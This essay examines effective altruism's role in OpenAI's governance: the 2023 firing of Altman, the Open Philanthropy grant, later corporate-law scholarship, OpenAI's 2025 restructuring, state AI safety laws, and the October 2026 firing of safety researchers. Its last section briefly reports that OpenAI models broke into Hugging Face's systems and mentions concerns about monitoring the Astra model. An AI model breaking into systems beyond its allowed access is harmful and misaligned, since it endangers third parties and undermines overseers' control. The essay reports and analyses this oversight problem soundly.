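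When Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the EA Forum, it was popular, with a score of 163, but so was a criticism of it by elifland, which got 59. Elifland agreed that effective altruists had done some very good things but thought Alexander had not shown that the movement's overall effect was good. Surveys suggested that most of its leaders and most committed members gave priority to the long-term future and global catastrophes, with AI the most common choice as the biggest concern. By their own standards, then, saving lives from malaria could not settle the matter if the movement had made AI more dangerous. (Alexander later admitted a mistake, which elifland said dealt with part of the criticism.)

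### The argument over influence inside AI companies

Effective altruists had long tried to influence AI companies from within, and whether they had made AI more dangerous depended partly on the effects of that effort. In March 2024 someone asked on the EA Forum what had gone wrong with the movement's involvement in OpenAI, hoping it was not too late to apply the lessons to Anthropic.

One answer in that discussion was that the mistake effective altruists made depends on what you expect from AI. If you think larger versions of current systems will soon lead to AGI, the mistake was helping OpenAI at all, because this made human extinction more likely. If you don't, the mistake was letting AI safety dominate effective altruism, so that even people who worked on other causes suffered when the crisis "blew up in Toner & McCauleys' faces". These criticisms are close to opposite, since the first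 implies that the movement should have opposed AI companies much harder and the second that it should have paid them less attention.

Someone else in the discussion doubted that there had been a clear mistake. They said that the effective altruists involved had perhaps handled a difficult situation as well as they could, that nobody knew what would have happened without them, and that it would be unwise to draw too much from a single event. That caution is reasonable, but it is also convenient for people who supported the strategy, because nobody will ever see how the alternative would have turned out.

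NickLaing had suggested on the Monday of the crisis that losing might even turn out well. If effective altruists had been wrong to play an "inside game", the backlash might force them to oppose the companies openly, which could slow AI more than trying to restrain strong market forces from within. It might also bring them closer to the general public. NickLaing did not claim that this was likely. Jelle Donders was more critical, and thought it had been predictable that narrow efforts with little transparency would backfire.

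Later a forum user asked in *Why doesn’t EA denounce OpenAI?* why the movement was not holding the company publicly accountable. The user had "yet to hear any strong voices" explain where effective altruism now stood on OpenAI, thought that figures such as MacAskill and Karnofsky should act, and worried that the association made the movement look hypocritical. The movement's leaders or organisations may have made statements or held reviews, but this user had not come across a clear enough answer.

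The case for influence from within rests on what insiders achieved. Alexander credited effective altruists with helping to found Anthropic and helping to persuade OpenAI to give 20% of its resources to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The second example now looks much weaker, because people who worked on or with the team later said that OpenAI had not come close to keeping its promise.

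Dario Amodei had a similar experience before he left OpenAI, according to the New Yorker investigation, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16* (2026). During negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the Charter's promise to help a safer rival that was close to AGI. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman at first denied that the provision was there. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he now runs a competitor. But if he is right, even a senior insider could win a safety commitment from Altman and then lose it in a contract with an investor.

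People at OpenAI could also have influence without belonging to the movement, and effective altruists may have put some of them off. A participant in the March 2024 thread regretted that researchers such as Joshua Achiam, who the participant thought did good work at OpenAI, seemed to "really dislike EA".

### Judging the grant by its results

Open Philanthropy justified its $30 million grant, and the board seat that came with it, by the influence it expected to gain. The clearest test of the strategy is therefore what that influence achieved.

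Mowshowitz quotes new evidence from the New Yorker investigation that Karnofsky objected when OpenAI was creating its capped-profit company, because he thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said. Notes from the time record that he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might be a reason to investigate the new structure further, and the minutes list his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

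If the notes are accurate, Karnofsky used his seat much as Open Philanthropy's supporters would have wanted when he objected to one of the most important decisions in OpenAI's history. But he had only one vote and could not stop it. His objection did not become public at the time, so it could not warn anyone outside the company.

The firing makes the grant harder to judge. Toner, whom Karnofsky reportedly invited to take his place, cast a vote the board needed to dismiss Altman. People who think the dismissal was right have a reason to count the grant as a partial success, while those who think it was a disaster can count her vote against the grant. But participants in the March 2024 thread pointed out that Toner's seat did not formally belong to Open Philanthropy, so neither side can attribute the outcome entirely to the grant.

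Results are also an imperfect test of a decision made in 2017, when Open Philanthropy could not have known that OpenAI would become so valuable or that a dispute over its chief executive would do so much damage to effective altruism. The better criticism of the grant may be that its supporters had no clear plan for what to do with the board seat if persuasion failed, even though Open Philanthropy could have known that one director has little power if the others disagree.

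### What changed as the evidence came out

Some effective altruists revised their opinions within days. On 20 November JWS withdrew two claims about the board after other users corrected them, and John G. Halstead complained that people were reacting strongly to very bad information. On 24 November, in the same first-day thread, Pablo wrote that there had been no evidence for Fermi–Dirac Distribution's charge of "grossly unprofessional" conduct by the board when it was made, and that the charge now looked increasingly likely to be wrong.

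Pablo was right about the lack of evidence, but the charge is now better supported than Pablo expected, because WilmerHale and Sutskever both later criticised the board's process.

Gwern grew more pessimistic about what the board had achieved, and wrote in March 2024 that the investigation was over and Altman had won. Gwern gave Sutskever a 90% chance of leaving or losing influence by the end of the year, and Murati a 75% chance. Both left in 2024. The forecasts suggest that Gwern understood the balance of power at OpenAI, but Sutskever's departure does not prove that Altman's side forced him out. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better.

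Mowshowitz had defended the directors' reasons since the crisis. In *OpenAI #16*, he wrote that the New Yorker's April 2026 reporting on the board fight was consistent with his own and added "a handful of new meaningful details". One was about a tense call after the firing, when the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall it.

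Mowshowitz thought some passages in the article made ordinary events look suspicious, and he found Altman's version of the separate quarrel with Musk more accurate. That makes his agreement with the article about the board fight a little more persuasive, though the reporting also supported what he had already published.

The guesses from the first weekend can also be checked against the deposition and the investigation. Titotal was wrong that the directors had no evidence to use against Altman. They had Sutskever's memos and Murati's screenshots, and chose not to use them in public. Jelle Donders, who gave the board the benefit of the doubt, wrote that it "must have thought things through in detail before pulling the trigger". The board had thought through the decision to fire Altman, but had given much less thought to the consequences.

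## How the episode changed views of safety-minded governance

Outside effective altruism, lawyers, investors and policy researchers argued about whether any board can hold an AI company to a safety mission when its investors and staff want something else. Some concluded that such boards endanger the business. Others wanted governments to enforce safety instead, or thought a better-designed board could have worked at OpenAI.

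### Directors whom investors cannot remove

During the crisis, people like Armstrong and Khosla accused the directors of destroying an enormously valuable company for the sake of an idea. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter later made a more careful version of this argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians". Such directors choose their own successors, can sacrifice investors' money to a mission, and answer to nobody else. The usual worry is that they will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter think they can also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission.

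They found only one earlier company with this arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors with authority over the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

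Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually started competing companies. "I'm not saying these people were bad people," Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, but he thought their attempt to make OpenAI safer had made it less safe.

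The claim about investors is only half right. The firing did put their money at risk, but OpenAI's valuation has since risen almost tenfold, so those who kept their shares did extremely well. The claim about safety is harder to judge. Fried told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety were gone, but this overlooks Zico Kolter, who had been a director for almost two years by then. Several of the researchers who left had complaints that began before the firing, so they might have left anyway.

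Fried and Reiter also rely mostly on 2023 press reports when they suggest that the directors acted partly out of concern for safety. They acknowledge that the real motive may have been something else, but argue that the result was the same. The result was the same, but the motive affects the lesson. If the directors fired Altman because they could not believe him, the arrangement was dangerous because nobody could overrule them, not because they were devoted to a mission. Fried and Reiter are probably right to doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused such a crisis, but such directors might have avoided it by keeping a chief executive they did not trust.

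(Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, and Larry Summers was among the people who commented on it.)

Two companies are a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter admit, but people who start AI companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Gioino reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati set up a board of this kind at their new companies. They may have had other reasons, since raising money is also easier without one. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, wrote that OpenAI's new directors were putting more pressure on the company to produce returns, and that there was little chance of another dramatic dismissal.

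### Whether companies can govern themselves

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to organisations linked to effective altruism and invested in AI start-ups, drew a different lesson within days. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Tallinn said he was still confused about what had happened, and cited a prediction market in which traders thought the episode had been bad for AI risk.

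Toner and McCauley had come to much the same conclusion by May 2024, when they called for regulation in The Economist. In a TED talk that year, Toner proposed that companies report incidents and let outside auditors check their work so that they "aren't just grading their own homework", as OODA Loop quotes her. Their experience on the board gave their argument more weight, but it wasn't the only source of Toner's opinion. IMD, a Swiss business school, noted in a commentary published the week after the firing that she had called on the US government to act a month earlier.

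Some legal scholars explained more generally why voluntary promises are weak. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft, both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce OpenAI could not replace. In Fried and Reiter's summary, the chapter also argues that employees who own shares become "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the company's social purpose. On this view, companies with unusual structures tend to drift towards ordinary profit-seeking even if nobody decides to abandon the mission.

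Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the company had relaxed one of its safety policies. Anthropic had previously paused work on models that it might classify as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Its leaders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and no investor is known to have forced the change. Competition can apparently weaken a voluntary commitment even when the people who made it still believe in it.

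Fried and Reiter reach a related conclusion, starting from the investors' point of view. They argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little for the public, because other companies will pursue the profitable projects that the guarded companies give up. Regulators should therefore not count on companies to solve the problem by appointing such boards.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave nonprofit control

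In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Investors' profits would no longer be capped. The nonprofit would own a significant minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

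Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the plan, pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025, that this description of the charitable work did not mention AI safety. (80,000 Hours was part of Effective Ventures when McCauley was a trustee there.)

In April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig requested permission for twelve former OpenAI employees to file a brief in Musk v. Altman (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). The former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning the mission that had attracted them to it. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Rosie Campbell.

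Todor Markov, another of the twelve, wrote in his own declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining OpenAI. He worked at Anthropic by then, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

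The brief did not simply continue the fight over Altman's dismissal. Campbell had signed the employees' letter for his return in 2023, and Markov traced his distrust to the exit agreements, which became public six months after the firing. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", which was true but did not answer the main objection, that the nonprofit would lose control.

OpenAI gave up that part of the plan the next month, after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed a different reorganisation on 28 October 2025.

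| | Before the reorganisation | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints every director; its safety committee can halt releases |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | About 10% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours | 26%, and a warrant for more shares |
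| Attorneys general's oversight of the company | Extensive, through the nonprofit | Much weaker | Regular meetings and advance notice of some changes |

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's valuation grows tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, and other investors and current and former employees own the remaining 47%.

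80,000 Hours counted 20 requirements attached by the attorneys general. They confirmed the safety committee's powers and secured two meetings a year with the nonprofit's board and four with senior staff. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their oversight. Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. OpenAI also kept its Charter, including the promise to help a safer competitor.

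Whitmer thought this was much better than the December 2024 plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". He mainly regretted the new terms for AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI built AGI, and the nonprofit would have governed AGI for the benefit of humanity. Microsoft's rights now last until 2032, and OpenAI can sell AGI much like any other product.

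Whitmer believes campaigners gave the attorneys general the confidence to stand up to a rich opponent. He was one of those campaigners, so he has an interest in crediting them, but OpenAI itself said it changed its mind after hearing from civic leaders and the two states.

The best evidence for Tallinn's conclusion is that OpenAI's directors were ready to give up nonprofit control after the company had promised for years to keep it. The nonprofit stayed in control largely because OpenAI had begun as a charity, so public officials could refuse to let the directors make the change. This limits the lesson, because a company that was never a charity would not need their permission.

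It is less clear how much of this resulted from the events of November 2023. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI wanted to reduce its guardians' power, which would be an obvious response to the firing. But they also report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on a for-profit company without a cap. Investors got rid of the cap but accepted the nonprofit's control, so the cap may have mattered more to them. The attorneys general's authority came from charity law, so they would have had it even if the board had never fired Altman.

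Fried and Reiter think the reorganisation did little to reduce the risk of another crisis. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. Other shareholders can now remove some of the company's directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and only with two-thirds of the votes the Foundation does not hold. The Foundation then appoints the replacements. Fried told Gioino that the current directors were "probably not going to do anything crazy", but that their successors might. He also thought OpenAI could return to the attorneys general for new terms if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

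### Laws that do not depend on a board

American states have begun to require some of what Toner proposed in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will take effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. The audits begin in 2028.

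The new laws resemble Toner's proposals, but the firing did not necessarily lead to them. Incident reports and outside audits are common in other regulated industries, and the new rules apply to every large developer, whatever kind of board it has.

The laws address a weakness that the former directors complained about, because a company that must publish its procedures and submit to an audit has less control over what outsiders know. But the laws let each company write its own safety framework, and a $1 million penalty is tiny for OpenAI.

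Companies can also pressure legislators. In December 2025 Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act with the language of California's law. The final version was apparently not an exact copy, since New York's reporting deadline is shorter. Greg Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that has opposed strict state regulation of AI.

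In that case OpenAI's employees seem to have restrained Brockman. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on 1 October that he had told staff he had no plans to give the group another $25m. The next day Garrison Lovely, who had defended effective altruists in the week of the firing, cited internal Slack messages in attributing the retreat to pressure from employees (*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely 2026). If he is right, the "superstakeholder" theory is too simple. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a popular chief executive and protect a share sale, but three years later some of them used it against the political spending of the company's president.

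### Proposals for a better design

Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen, two American law professors, think companies still need better boards. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), they judged OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company ineffective, mainly because so many safety researchers had left. They proposed that states change corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety.

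Their model is the audit committee of a publicly traded company, which oversees the company's accounts and auditors, includes a financial expert, and receives whistleblower complaints about accounting. Under a similar rule for safety, an AI company could not abolish its committee when it became inconvenient, and its competitors would need one too. That would help with the problem Fried and Reiter describe, in which companies without such safeguards take over whatever companies with them give up.

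OpenAI already has something close to this in its Safety and Security Committee, which its agreement with the attorneys general requires it to keep. Its members in November 2025 were Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman and D'Angelo. Whitmer thought they were a good team but worried they would struggle to block a product worth billions of dollars.

The comparison with accounting is also imperfect because an audit committee can rely on outside accountants who apply settled rules, whereas people who test AI models have no equally settled way to decide whether one is safe. A law could quickly create a similar committee for AI safety, but developing reliable standards for it would take much longer.

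In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas called it alarming that a company, and to some extent everyone else, was at the mercy of four people who had barely explained themselves. That complaint applies whether or not the four were right about Altman. Landemore and Tasioulas wanted a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. OpenAI has not adopted one, although the attorneys general who now oversee it are elected officials.

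Anthropic's design is the obvious alternative, but the company adopted it in June 2023, before the crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and now appoint four of its seven directors. Some of the first trustees came from the same circles as OpenAI's old board. They included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US.

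Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, Anthropic's trustees can lose their power. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic has not said how large. The trust's four appointees also make up 57% of the board, but some decisions need the votes of 61% of the directors or the agreement of a particular director chosen by investors. Fried and Reiter call the shareholders' power a "kill switch". They expect it to deter the trustees from extreme decisions, but acknowledge that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

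Such a switch might have made the crisis at OpenAI more orderly, but it probably would not have changed the outcome. Investors had no legal power to remove the directors in 2023, yet most of the directors were set to leave within five days. Nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement in a comparable dispute. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, which could bring in many shareholders with no particular attachment to its mission.

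Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA doubts that better design can do much. In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, published by LexBlog, he argues that OpenAI's new structure creates real obstacles but in the wrong places. States created public benefit corporations so that ordinary businesses could give up some profit for a good cause without their directors breaking the law. OpenAI started with the good cause and used the same legal form to make room for profit, so the law now protects its directors when they move away from the mission. A formal veto also does little against commercial pressure that builds slowly and never produces a single decision to block.

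Goldblatt uses a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as his test. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Goldblatt writes that Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, despite its more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. He concludes that the conviction of a company's leaders made the difference.

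One dispute between a government and two companies cannot prove that structure is unimportant. Anthropic's trustees and directors may have made it easier for its chief executive to take the risk, for example by not threatening to replace him. Relying on a leader's convictions is also what OpenAI's founders had hoped to avoid. Goldblatt still sees some use in formal rules, because they can make a failure visible and damaging enough for governments to respond.

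### The dismissals of October 2026

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni tested some of these ideas. The Wall Street Journal first reported them on 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to review the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

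OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak and Wang gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed her access even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. All three denied leaking the concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, which The Information had reported in September.

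OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, which any technology company would want to protect. But OpenAI has not said what each fired employee did, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished carelessness or discouraged people from being frank with an evaluator. The old board left the public similarly unable to judge its decision to fire Altman in 2023.

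The case also shows how much an outside evaluation can depend on the company's goodwill. Nolan reports that OpenAI let in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, and that critics thought METR had too little time and access. METR needed employees such as Korbak, whom OpenAI could dismiss, to explain what had happened. In their open letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see.

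Whistleblower law probably would not have helped the three fired employees. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, said California protects employees who report problems to the government or within their own company, but not those who tell a private organisation. He thought the law probably should not protect that last group, and withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three. His distinction makes sense for ordinary trade secrets, but it is harder to apply when a company has invited the private organisation in and made an employee responsible for talking to it. Mandatory audits could settle some of this by giving auditors a legal right to information, so that employees answering their questions would not have to guess how much the company wanted to share.

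After the dismissals, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand more information. In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The inquiry was not about the dismissals, but unlike METR and the three researchers, Bonta could compel OpenAI to hand over information.
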